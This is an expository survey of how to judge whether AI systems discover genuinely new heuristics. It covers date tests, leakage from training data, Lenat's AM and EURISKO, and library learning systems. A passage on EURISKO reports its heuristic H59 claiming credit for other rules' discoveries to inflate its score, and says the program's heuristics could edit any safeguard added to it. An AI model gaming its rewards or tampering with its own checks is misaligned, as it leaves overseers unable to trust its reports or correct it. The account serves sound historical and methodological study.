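In a date test, a machine gets only what people knew before some date and must rediscover something they found later. BACON, an early program by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others, worked on the same principle. It looked for constant ratios, products and differences in tables of measurements and, as King describes, recovered the form of well-known scientific laws. The weakness is that whoever chooses the measurements already knows which ones matter.

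Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, applied a date test to current models. They collected 110 mathematical questions that were open at the start of 2026 and for which a solution has since been located. They ran seven AI agents on 40 of these, for up to three hours per attempt, and accepted only proofs that two independent checkers verified in Lean. The agents worked under three conditions: without outside sources, with searches limited to material public before 6 January 2026, and with the live web.

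Without outside sources, the agents solved between 0 and 3 of the 40 problems when they decided when to stop. When the researchers kept restarting them until the time ran out, the best agent solved 7. Most of these successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. Searching the older literature made no consistent difference. With the live web, one agent solved 27, but 167 of the 181 successes in this condition came from attempts that had opened a page containing a solution. For example, the agents failed in all 28 attempts at Erdős Problem 152 without the live web and succeeded in 11 of 14 with it.

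The test measures what one agent can do in three hours, so the low scores without the web don't show that machines can't solve such problems. For 55 of the 110 questions, the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics. Simply telling the agents to continue also raised GPT-6.1-sol's score from 2 to 7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0 to 4.

*OpenFrontiers* also found a problem with relying on training cutoff dates. If an OpenAI model solved a question in May, a later OpenAI model may have learned from its solution, even if that solution was unpublished at the later model's cutoff. For each model, Yao and colleagues therefore excluded questions solved before its cutoff or by its own company's AI. This left 15 of the 40 questions for the OpenAI models, and GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of them.

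Other researchers have compared results on work published before and after a model's training cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) tested agents on research tasks drawn from 30 papers and found that they did worse on papers published after the cutoff. This is consistent with models relying on memory, though some of the cutoff dates were estimates and the later papers may have been harder.

### Models trained only on old text

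The most direct way to keep a model from knowing the answer is to train it only on text written before the answer was discovered. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest asking such models for later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machines Alan Turing described in 1936, but they report no results for these.

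In a smaller experiment, they gave models trained on the old text a few example programs in Python and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small edits to an example. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that reverses the shift. This program was new to the model, since nobody had written a program for a digital computer by 1930, but writing it is a long way from inventing a heuristic.

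These models are also weak, which makes their failures hard to interpret. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from 1700 to 1913. It answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77%. If it couldn't come up with an idea from 1920, we wouldn't know whether the idea couldn't be derived from what was known by 1913 or the model wasn't capable enough.

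### Why leakage is hard to exclude

Later knowledge gets into old text in mundane ways. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits. Books can carry the wrong date, or an introduction that someone added a century later. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI models insert modern facts when they transcribe old pages. Despite their filtering, their own model still learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

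Leakage can also happen after the main training, when developers teach a model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that using a current Claude model to grade their model's answers shapes its behaviour anachronistically. Luo and colleagues guarded against leakage by requiring every word of a training answer to appear in the historical passage it was based on, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

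To check whether later information had leaked into the training data, both teams measured the probability a model assigns to descriptions of historical events. For models trained on old text, this probability falls for events after the cutoff, while for a modern model it stays fairly flat. Because the check averages over thousands of events, it can't rule out that a stray footnote gave away the particular idea a test asks for.

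Simpler precautions on modern models are weaker. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a model to act as if it knew nothing after some date does not reliably remove the later knowledge. *IdeaScientist* (2026) blocked its agents from retrieving papers published from January 2026 onwards, then asked each of five models to describe ten later papers from the title alone. It concludes that this screens for memory but cannot prove that a model had never seen a paper. A model may also have absorbed an idea without seeing the paper's title. The wording of a test can also give away the answer. For example, a request for a flying machine with rotating blades already describes most of a helicopter.

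Some researchers test novelty without relying on dates. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms and ask models to reconstruct the solution. This makes recall harder, but a capable model may still recognise the puzzle. Another approach is to use invented laws. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), the British research agency ARIA reports putting an AI system into five simulated worlds with laws unlike those on Earth, which the system had to discover by experiment. Recent models did much better than earlier ones, though unevenly across the worlds. The system could not have looked up the laws because nobody had published them, but the designers already knew them.

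### Difference in behaviour

Two heuristics can be written differently but make the same choices. In bin packing, for example, the Best Fit rule can be written as choosing, among the bins with room for the item, the one with the highest fullness, the highest squared fullness or the least space left. A behavioural test therefore runs the candidate and the known methods on the same problems and counts how often their choices differ. For the same reason, researchers have compared the chess games of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself, with human games.

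The result depends heavily on which problems are used. On 5, 7, 3, 5 the gap rule makes the same choices as Best Fit, and on 5, 7, 2, 3, 3 it makes the same choices as First Fit, so you need both lists to see that it is neither. If every item is larger than 5, no two fit in one bin, and all packing rules look identical.

A count of differences can also make a trivial change look like a new idea. If Best Fit breaks ties in favour of the newest bin instead of the oldest, it will often put items in different bins, but the loads always come out the same. A version that opens a new bin for every tenth item does behave differently, but it is a worse rule.

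### Transfer

To test transfer, researchers freeze the rule, then try it on problems of another size or type and compare it with known methods. If we multiply everything in the packing example by ten, with bins of 100 and items of 50, 70, 20, 30 and 30, no item can leave a gap of exactly 1. The gap rule then behaves like Best Fit and uses three bins. A better version would avoid leaving any nonzero gap smaller than the smallest item, and it uses two bins at both scales. But somebody has to supply the smallest size in advance.

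Unequal effort can distort the comparison. The main optimizer study in *CliffSearch* used every candidate to train the same small network on the same text with fixed settings. Because it did not tune the settings for each candidate, an optimizer that beat Adam there might lose on a larger network or once both were tuned. Transfer does not show novelty by itself, since Best Fit works on many kinds of packing problems and is decades old, but it does help distinguish a heuristic from a trick that happens to suit the evaluator's examples.

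### Later use by others

A heuristic that other people adopt was probably worth finding. Citation counts are the usual measure, but Liu and Zhai note that these counts mix novelty with impact. A famous laboratory can popularise an old method, and a good idea can go unread for years.

The absence of later papers on an idea is weak evidence, particularly when the idea is unusual. Jansen and colleagues searched only six months of later papers, and in that time researchers were least likely to have tested the laws that differed most from existing work. Independent publication of the same idea, which ClaimNov used as a sign of genuine novelty, at least shows that other people thought the idea worthwhile. But this sign is becoming less reliable, because many researchers now use the same few language models, and the same idea in two papers may have come from one model.

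### Judging a claimed new heuristic

This order puts the cheaper tests early, since any of them can settle the matter.

1. Write the heuristic down with its conditions. List each thing that is supposed to be new, such as the rule, its range of problems or the result, and say whether it is supposed to be new to the machine or new to the record.
2. Rerun the result with an evaluator that the search did not use. Treat an implausibly good score as a bug until someone has explained it.
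3. Compare the heuristic's choices with those of the known methods, on problems chosen to tell them apart. If it always agrees with one of them, it is a rediscovery.
4. Search the prior art for each item on the list separately, using the vocabulary of several fields, and ask specialists in those fields. Record the closest earlier work even if it falls short.
5. For anything supposedly new to the machine, collect the prompts, the search logs, the starting vocabulary, the training cutoff and any solutions by related models. If the developers won't release these, drop that part of the claim.
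6. Freeze the heuristic and test it on larger and different problems, tuning the known methods with equal care.
7. Give a verdict on each item, with the date of the search. Repeat the search a year or two later, and check then whether anyone else has used the heuristic.

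## What AM and EURISKO discovered and why they stalled

Nearly all the evidence about AM and EURISKO comes from Lenat, who wrote the programs, ran them and judged their output. AM, from 1976, rediscovered a good deal of arithmetic. EURISKO, which he described in 1983, has the better claim to invention. By his account it wrote heuristics that nobody had given it, and it designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running. For decades outsiders had little to study except his papers, but the source code of both programs turned up after he died in 2023.

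### How AM worked

AM defined mathematical concepts, collected examples of them and guessed at how they were connected. It did not solve problems or prove theorems. Lenat's Stanford thesis, *AM* (1976), describes the 115 concepts he supplied at the start. They came from the elementary theory of sets and lists and included equality, union and deleting an item. He supplied nothing about numbers or proof.

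AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with labelled slots. There were about 25 kinds of slot, including the concept's definition, examples, generalizations and a numerical rating of its worth. Most slots began empty, and all AM did was choose a slot and try to fill it. A well-developed frame for prime numbers would hold examples such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, the failed example 12, the generalization "numbers with an even number of divisors" and any conjectures about primes.

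To choose its next job, AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks with reasons attached. One cycle went like this:

1. AM took the task with the highest priority, say "fill in examples of prime numbers".
2. It gathered the heuristics stored with that concept and with more general ones, such as "number".
3. It ran them until they finished or the task had used up its allowance of time and memory. Better reasons earned a larger allowance.
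4. The heuristics filled slots, defined new concepts or added new tasks to the agenda, each with a reason.

If a heuristic proposed a task already on the agenda and supplied a new reason for it, the task moved up. Tasks similar to the last one got a small bonus, which kept AM on one subject for a while. The reasons were English sentences, and AM could only check whether two of them were the same.

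Lenat wrote about 250 heuristics by hand. One was to try generalizing a concept if AM found very few examples of it, because a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. "Very few" stood for a threshold in the program, between one example per thousand failures and one per twenty. Lenat found that large changes to such numbers rarely altered what AM did.

AM wrote its definitions as short programs in LISP, a language whose programs are lists that other programs can edit. For example, the definition of "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout and get a working test for lists of lists. It then created a frame for the new definition and, if it reached that task on its agenda, searched for examples that would show what the definition described.

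### From sets to prime numbers

AM arrived at numbers by generalizing equality. When it compared sets, it rarely found two that were equal, and one of its heuristics was to generalize concepts with few examples. LISP can define equality of two lists recursively, by checking that their first items are equal and that the remainders are equal. Without the check on the first items, the program tests only whether both lists end at the same point, which gave AM the concept "same length".

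AM then reached numbers through another of its starting concepts, an operation called Canonize. Given a loose test and a strict one, Canonize looks for a way to convert things to a standard form, so that two things pass the loose test exactly when their standard forms pass the strict one. When the loose test is "same length" and the strict one is "equal", replacing every item in a collection with the same symbol works. The collections (cat, dog, sun) and (5, 7, 3) both become (T, T, T), which can serve as the number three. Having Canonize from the start made numbers easier for the program to discover.

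AM defined natural numbers during its 44th task and multiplication during its 57th. It then reached multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition, and raised the concept's worth when the definitions turned out to agree. One of its heuristics was to consider the inverse of any interesting function, and inverting multiplication led to divisors. Lenat published the steps that followed.

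| Task | What AM examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Examples of "divisors of" | 26 examples, such as 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the number 6 |
| 66 | Numbers with very few divisors | None with 0; only the number 1 with 1; 24 with 2; 11 with 3, all of them perfect squares |
| 67 | Square roots of the numbers with 3 divisors | All of them had exactly 2 divisors |
| 79 | All the ways to write a number as a product | One of the ways always used only primes |
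| 80 | The ways that use only primes | Every number above 1 had exactly one |

AM found the pattern in task 66 with a simple procedure. It picked one of the eleven numbers at random, 49, and listed the other known concepts it belonged to, which were odd numbers and perfect squares. It tested both on the other ten numbers and found that all ten were perfect squares, but not all were odd. In task 67 it also checked the converse, that squaring a number with two divisors gives a number with three. It estimated the chance of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the worth of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers primes.

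At task 80, AM conjectured the unique factorization theorem. A few tasks later, it applied the same procedure to sums and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM rated unique factorization as probably useful and Goldbach's conjecture as unpromising. One of its rules classed conjectures as natural if they linked a new concept to the operation it came from, and AM had derived primes from division.

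These discoveries were new to AM, but Lenat says plainly that it found no mathematics new to mankind on its own. It came closest when the heuristic about extremes that had led it to primes also led it to numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat had never heard of these numbers and worked out some new results about them himself, but the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

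Lenat later wrote in the EURISKO paper that AM's discovery of arithmetic also had little significance, because AM began with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to a sum or product, so Lenat had supplied a good part of the answer.

### Where AM ran down

AM did worse the further it got from its starting concepts. It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties and stopped exploring it. It never properly developed the concepts of remainder, "greater than" or greatest common divisor, and its number theory went no further. Lenat blamed the heuristics, because AM was using rules about sets to explore numbers and could not write the rules about numbers that it needed. He thought a program would always have this trouble, because heuristics are compiled from past experience.

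Seven years later, Lenat gave a second explanation. AM's first definitions were a couple of lines of LISP, short enough for small edits to work. The definitions it built from other definitions grew to half a page, and edits to those mostly failed.

Lenat tried to have AM explore heuristics as one more subject, but this failed because of the same problem. The if-part and the then-part of a heuristic were each a single block of LISP code that could run to more than a page.

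Besides length, another problem was that a program that edits only the wording of rules cannot tell which edits will fail. Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) gives an example. Three rules for cleaning up chemical spills call for lime on sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. The lime runs out, so a program replaces "lime" with "lye", the most similar substance. The new rules work for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where the lime only had to neutralize the acid. The rule for sulphuric acid fails because there the lime also formed a solid that settled out, while the compound that lye forms stays dissolved. The three original rules have the same wording, so the program needs the reason behind each rule to tell which edit is bad.

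### How EURISKO handled heuristics

EURISKO stored each heuristic as a frame, as AM had stored sets and numbers, and split it into dozens of slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, and another held the full test. Others held the conjectures to make, the concepts to define and what to print at the end. Lenat found these slots by looking for repeated code in his old heuristics. Many of them printed something just before they finished, for instance, so printing became a slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small edits began to produce useful heuristics again.

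EURISKO also recorded how often each heuristic had run, how long it took and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000, among other things. Since heuristics were now concepts like any other, the program's heuristics for improving concepts also applied to heuristics. Lenat describes one case of this step by step.

One of EURISKO's heuristics, H12, had worked many times. Another heuristic was to generalize operators with many successes, so EURISKO added generalizing H12 to its agenda. When EURISKO reached that task, a third heuristic made a copy, H12′, that joined the conditions of H12's quick test with OR instead of AND. H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12 but passed the full test no more often, so EURISKO classified the change as a mistake and deleted H12′.

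It then wrote several rules, each of which would have ruled out H12′ from the start:

- Never replace AND with OR in an if-part of a heuristic.
- Never generalize the quick test of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

Most of these rules probably went too far, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded the results. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

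This is a real example of a program writing a heuristic about heuristics and then testing it. The rule is modest. Any programmer would expect OR to let more cases through than AND, and the advice is mainly useful to a program that edits rules by swapping words.

### Eight domains

Lenat reports work in eight domains, plus some on oil spills that relied mostly on the underlying representation language.

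| Domain | Main result |
|---|---|
| War-game fleets | Won tournaments in 1981 and 1982 |
| Sets and numbers | Repeated many of AM's discoveries; 200 interesting concepts out of 1,000 |
| LISP programming | Exposed a fault that slowed down one of LISP's equality tests |
| Simulated evolution | Learned which traits should change together |
| Games in general | Applied strategies from chess and bridge to Go, at a low level of play |
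| Three-dimensional chips | Designed a small device that computes two logic functions at once |
| Heuristics | Wrote rules about rules, as with H12 |
| Representation | Split overfull slots into more specific ones |

Mathematics is the fairest basis for comparing EURISKO with AM. Fifty heuristics, more general than AM's 243, covered most of what AM had done. In about 500 hours EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts, and the program and then a person judged 200 of them interesting. Eleven of the 200 were heuristics and seven were new kinds of slot. One heuristic said that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, you should usually look for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO got this from cases where multiplying was quick and finding every factorization was slow. Lenat calls it useful, but he admits that the program found no powerful new heuristic specific to sets or numbers,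 and he suggests that mathematicians had already found the powerful ones.

The chip designs have a better claim to being previously unknown. EURISKO first combined materials and electric fields, and it quickly rediscovered the standard transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor and the project's expert, decided this was too low-level, and the team switched to describing paths for current. Heuristics that favoured symmetry then produced the two-function device almost at once. Only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, so the heuristics still had a lot of searching to do, but a person had chosen the level at which they worked.

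Lenat says that in simulated evolution, animals improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations and hardly at all when the mutations were random. That is the right comparison, but he gives no figures for it in the EURISKO paper.

### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO became famous through a tournament of the science-fiction game *Traveller*, in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of warships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 settings with some ten possible values each, so a single ship could be designed in around 10^50 ways, and a fleet could have 100 ships. The battles themselves needed little skill.

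Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, armour, damage and the rules of battle, along with a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships and a set of operations for changing a fleet. EURISKO then simulated battles between fleets. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser, wrote several rules that would have favoured the winning design and checked them against past battles. If more than one rule fit, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.

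The changes were random at first. Soon EURISKO had rules favouring more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. A broader rule was to choose a nearly extreme value, just short of the limit, in nearly every design decision. The final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100.

EURISKO made other discoveries by accident. In one simulated battle, a fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and quick that the enemy could never hit it. EURISKO made a rule to include such a ship, and then looked for a weapon that could destroy one. It also exploited the rule for casualties. A hit on the crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 for example. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit still left enough crew.

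The game's designers had computed that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships, and most entrants brought similar fleets. In a typical battle of the 1981 tournament, EURISKO lost 15 of its 96 ships in the first exchange of fire, and the enemy lost 5 of its 20. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. Several opponents resigned early, and the opponent in the final resigned without fighting after Lenat explained how EURISKO could use the unhittable ship to avoid defeat indefinitely.

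The organizers closed the loopholes in the rules for 1982. This made many of EURISKO's specific designs illegal, but most of its general rules about the game still held. The rule about near-extremes quickly led it to a ship with almost no defence, which proved important in the final. EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships, whereas its 1981 fleet had been slow and heavily armoured. This is some evidence of transfer, though only from one edition of a game to the next. Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 rules when he wrote his paper, but officials said they would abolish the tournament if EURISKO won again, and he withdrew the program.

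Lenat also estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and he thought neither could have won alone. EURISKO came up with all the unusual designs and recognized the importance of most of them, and Lenat spotted the rest. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The program used about 1,300 hours of machine time on fleets, so on that schedule he stepped in roughly a hundred times. The 60/40 split is an impression, since he never ran the program without these interventions.

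Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found loopholes in a rulebook, and that little of what it found would apply to real ships. He thought the program had an advantage because most players copied real naval practice, while EURISKO was not constrained by common sense.

### The rule that took credit for other rules' work

H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, soon reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat could not see what was so good about it, so he monitored it. He found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and EURISKO's normal reward system then raised H59's score. This story is often retold as a rule that raised its own score, but in Lenat's account H59 never changed its score directly.

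Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the heuristics could edit any part of EURISKO, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small core of code where the rest of the program could not change it. He also reports that, in an experiment he calls ill-advised, EURISKO wrote a heuristic to delete all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. EURISKO happened to delete that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem.

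Both stories rely on Lenat's own account, but the design he describes makes them plausible, because a program that can rewrite its evaluator will eventually find changes that raise scores without improving anything.

### Why EURISKO stalled

Lenat ended his 1983 paper by saying that EURISKO now worked, so he does not describe a stall, but he does report several limits. He had written the program's control loop as frames so that EURISKO could improve it, but its changes to the loop "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to its poor knowledge of programming. It had similar trouble with ordinary LISP code, because a large program has thousands of interdependent parts and a random change nearly always breaks it. EURISKO succeeded only with functions that Lenat had already split into slots. In one run it learned to overwrite data that LISP depended on, which wrecked the system it was running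 on.

Many of EURISKO's "new" concepts were old ones in another form, so it needed a special procedure to catch them. It also kept needing new slots, about one for every seven heuristics it found. EURISKO could propose slots itself, as when it split a crowded list of chip parts into gates, wires and so on, but it rarely did. Lenat thought this was one of the most important things the program could do in the long run. Later systems have expanded their vocabularies through library learning.

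He also said that a good subject should be largely unexplored, too big to search by hand, rich in heuristics and easy to simulate. EURISKO did best in *Traveller* and chip design, the subjects that best met these conditions. But Lenat admits that the argument is circular, since he derived the conditions from the same successes and failures that they explain.

A simulator also limits what a program can discover. In his paper on theory formation, Lenat points out that a program experimenting in a simulated Newtonian world might rediscover Newton's laws but could never find Einstein's. By the same logic, a program that tests fleets with the *Traveller* rulebook can learn only about the game's rules.

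In 1987, Haase wrote that AM's promise "was not borne out" and that no automated super-mathematicians had appeared. By then Lenat was working on Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge that people entered largely by hand. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat first intended Cyc to supply EURISKO with knowledge. If so, he had come to think that EURISKO lacked knowledge as well as a good language, which would support the view that it used up what he had put into it.

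### What critics said

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published the best-known critique of AM in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1984. They compared Lenat's claims with what he had disclosed about how the program worked and complained that readers could not tell what had produced the discoveries. Some steps seemed to need heuristics he had not described, and it was unclear how much the user had contributed.

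The thesis gives some grounds for both complaints. Lenat lists 242 heuristics in an appendix, but largely in English, and a phrase like "very few" can leave out a number that a programmer would need. He says he excluded any heuristic that could help in only one situation, but outsiders could not check this from a paraphrase. In the printed run, the user only names concepts and asks for explanations. But Lenat tidied the wording of that run and left out many of its tasks, about half of which he thought interesting. Elsewhere the user did more. AM kept breaking off to study concepts it had just defined, so someone had to tell it to ignore them before it could finish collecting examples for its starting concepts.

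Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal. They attributed AM's success to the fit between LISP and mathematics. If they were right, a rather different set of heuristics might have done nearly as well. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in a program's discoveries. AM had a LISP test that some numbers passed, but a person recognized those numbers as primes and so connected them with what people know about primes.

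Lenat did experiment on AM, so Dietterich's complaint that nobody did the follow-up studies is a little too harsh. Lenat changed the worth numbers, removed starting concepts and tampered with heuristics. AM withstood many kinds of "de-tuning", but a few concepts, such as equality, mattered enormously. When he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there. When he made it alternate its best task with a random one, it ran half as fast. He treated this as a mild effect, but it is what you would expect if the random tasks achieved nothing. The missing experiments would separate the effect of the heuristics from that of LISP, for example by making random edits to the same definitions and applying the same tests of interest.

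Other people rebuilt the programs. Bruce Porter's group at the University of Texas at Austin rewrote AM in the logic programming language Prolog, and *am-utexas* preserves their code. Cyrano, Haase's version of EURISKO, is more informative because it led him to require that a program be able to build on its own new concepts. Haase credited Lenat with an unusual willingness to explain a program's failures, when most AI projects ended after a few impressive examples. Cyrano supports Lenat's diagnosis, but it does not show how much of EURISKO's output came from the program itself.

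### The recovered source code

Lenat said in later years that he had kept no copy of either program. Stanford researchers had access to AM in the 1970s, and the thesis explains which files to take "if you want to steal AM", but he kept the source of EURISKO to himself. In November 2023, a programmer known online as White_Flame searched for the file names from the thesis and found Lenat's old account on SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. His files, which had been password-protected until his death, included AM, EURISKO and material on *Traveller*.

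EURISKO's code still runs. A programmer called seveno4 loaded it into Medley, a modern revival of the LISP system Lenat used, "with almost no changes", and has published instructions for running it. This shows that EURISKO was a working program and not just a description in a paper. But seveno4's repository has no record of what the program does when left running, so we can't tell from it whether EURISKO would find its best heuristics again.

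The state of the recovered AM code is less certain. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that the concepts file is much newer than the others, so a faithful run may need one of the older versions in the archive. Nobody has yet shown in that source that the recovered program can reach the concept of prime numbers.

### What would settle how much EURISKO invented

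Every frame in EURISKO has slots for its creator, its date and the way it was made. The frame for energy guns, for example, shows that Lenat made it on 4 June 1981 by editing the frame for nuclear missiles. George Johnson, a journalist who wrote about EURISKO in 1984, reported that the creator slots all listed Lenat at first, and that more and more of them listed heuristics as the program played. Somebody could count these entries in the recovered files and trace which machine-made rules shaped the winning fleets. The count would miss Lenat's later corrections, such as his rewriting of some of what EURISKO found in number theory, but dated versions of the same file would show them.

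A rerun would tell us more. Lenat's 1,300 hours were on a Xerox workstation from about 1981, and a modern computer could repeat them many times. Researchers would need the *Traveller* concepts as they stood before the first simulated battle, which may or may not be among the recovered files. They could then run EURISKO three ways, with the same number of simulated battles each time:

- Leave it alone, with nobody removing bad heuristics. If it bogs down after a few days, Lenat's regular checks were doing much of the evaluator's work, and 60% is too modest a share for him.
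- Replace its heuristics with random changes to the fleet, and keep whatever wins. If this also arrives at a swarm of small armoured ships, the credit belongs mostly to the simulator and to the gaps in the rulebook.
- Start it on the 1982 rules twice, once with the heuristics from 1981 and once without them. If the old heuristics save a lot of battles, EURISKO had learned something reusable.

A search of the prior art would have to cover the fleets that *Traveller* players had published before July 1981 and, for the chip device, the patents and papers of the time. Contemporary opinions would also help. Stanford's archives hold *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project*, a three-page review that the researcher Barbara Hayes-Roth (1983) wrote in May of the year the EURISKO paper appeared.

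## Programs that build their own libraries of reusable abstractions

Lenat gave EURISKO its slots after noticing that certain pieces of code kept appearing in his old heuristics. In library learning, the program finds and names the recurring pieces itself. If this worked well, machines would no longer depend on people for their vocabularies. But researchers have known since the 1980s that learning more can make a program slower.

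### The utility problem

Steven Minton and others at Carnegie Mellon University built PRODIGY, a program that planned how to stack blocks, move a robot between rooms and schedule jobs in a workshop. By working out why earlier choices had succeeded or failed, PRODIGY learned control rules for choosing among its options at each step. Like Lenat's heuristics, each control rule had an if-part, which PRODIGY had to test at every step, whether or not the rule applied. As PRODIGY learned more rules, testing them could take longer than the search they saved. This became known as the utility problem.

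Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, pointed out that the benefits of a rule must outweigh the cost of testing whether it applies. Per test, that means

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − cost of matching it

Suppose a rule takes 5 milliseconds to match, applies one time in ten and saves 40 milliseconds when it applies. It saves an average of 4 milliseconds per test, so testing it slows PRODIGY down by 1 millisecond on average. The rule is correct, but it would be worth keeping only if it applied more than one time in eight.

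PRODIGY therefore monitored its rules as it worked and discarded those that took more time than they saved. In a review of Minton's book about the system, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. With these it solved problems two to three times faster, close to its speed with hand-written rules. Zito-Wolf also notes that ineffective rules can dilute the savings credited to good ones, so the program may misjudge both.

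A larger vocabulary has a similar drawback. A program that tries every string of symbols from a vocabulary of ten, shortest first, has a trillion strings of twelve symbols to try. If naming a common fragment shortens a solution from twelve symbols to six, the vocabulary grows to eleven, but there are only 11⁶ strings of six symbols, about 1.8 million. But any problem that still needs twelve of the original symbols now takes about three times as long, because 11¹² is about 3.1 trillion. Adding twenty useless symbols to the original ten would make such a problem take about half a million times as long.

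A program that builds a library should also remove some of what it has learned. *Forgetting to learn logic programs* (2019) describes a system that could remove learned programs as well as add them, and it learned substantially better than systems that kept everything. The result depended on how the system chose what to remove. The simpler method, which removed programs that duplicated others in form, worked better. The other method estimated how removing a program would affect later searches, but it rarely removed anything and did no better than keeping everything.

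### Keeping what shortens the programs

DreamCoder is the best-known library learner. It works on a set of tasks, such as editing text or drawing simple figures, and goes round a loop of waking and sleeping:

1. While awake, it searches for a program that solves each task, written in its current vocabulary. A neural network looks at the task and suggests which functions to try first.
2. In the first sleep phase, it rewrites the programs that worked to bring out what they have in common, and adds the best shared pieces to the vocabulary.
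3. In the second sleep phase, it trains the network, partly on tasks it has solved and partly on "dreams", which are random programs in the new vocabulary paired with their output.

The network helps with the utility problem. If it can pick out the few functions that suit a task, the rest of the library slows the search very little.

DreamCoder chooses abstractions by compression. It looks for the library that minimizes the combined size of the library and all the solved programs rewritten with it. It measures size using probabilities, but counting symbols shows the idea. Suppose three 12-symbol programs, 36 symbols in total, share a 7-symbol fragment. Naming the fragment adds its 7 symbols to the library once and shortens each program to 6 symbols, the 5 others plus the new name. The total falls to 7 + 18 = 25. As with "slack" in bin packing, naming a fragment that is used only once doesn't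 help, because it would turn 12 symbols into 13.

In general, naming a fragment of s symbols that occurs n times saves n(s − 1) − s symbols, where the final s is the length of the definition. If definitions weren't counted, the best library would contain every complete solution under its own name, and every program would shrink to a single symbol.

Compression, though, counts how often a fragment occurred in programs the system has already written, whereas the utility of a PRODIGY rule depends on how often it will apply to future problems. The two measures agree only if the future problems resemble the old ones.

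### How Stitch and babble find shared fragments

Shared fragments are hard to find because the useful ones usually have gaps that each program fills differently. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three small programs. One computes 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, another computes 3 + 4 × (3 + x) for every x in a list, and the last computes 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)). The best abstraction is 3 + a × b, where a and b are the gaps.

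DreamCoder finds such pieces by considering the many equivalent ways to write each program, and the number of ways grows exponentially. Stitch, built by Bowers and colleagues, constructs the abstraction directly. It starts with a gap and fills it in step by step, checking at each step where the unfinished piece fits. For example, "3 + something" fits four places in the three programs, including the 3 + x inside the second, while "3 + something × something" fits only three of those places.

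Filling a gap never adds places that fit, and naming a piece can't save more symbols at a place than the place contains. The four places that fit "3 + something" contain 7, 7, 3 and 7 symbols, so no abstraction of that form can save more than 24. If Stitch has already found a complete abstraction that saves more, it can skip every abstraction beginning "3 +".

Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and produced libraries that compressed the programs as well or better. It could process collections of a few hundred programs in seconds or minutes, while DreamCoder's method could not handle even the simplest of them. After finding an abstraction, Stitch rewrites all the programs with it and searches again, so later abstractions can contain earlier ones.

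*BABBLE* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool, babble, that compares pairs of expressions, keeping what they share and leaving a gap where they differ. It compares pairs because a fragment is worth naming only if it occurs at least twice. Suppose one expression draws a hexagon at its original size by repeating a side 6 times, turning a sixth of a circle each time. Another draws an octagon at double size by repeating a side 8 times, turning an eighth of a circle each time. Babble uses the same gap wherever one has a 6 and the other has an 8, and a second gap for the sizes 1 and 2. The result is a function that draws a regular polygon with any number of sides at any size.

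babble can also use equations that people supply. A purely textual comparison misses that 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add 1 to something. If babble has the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter, it finds the common function.

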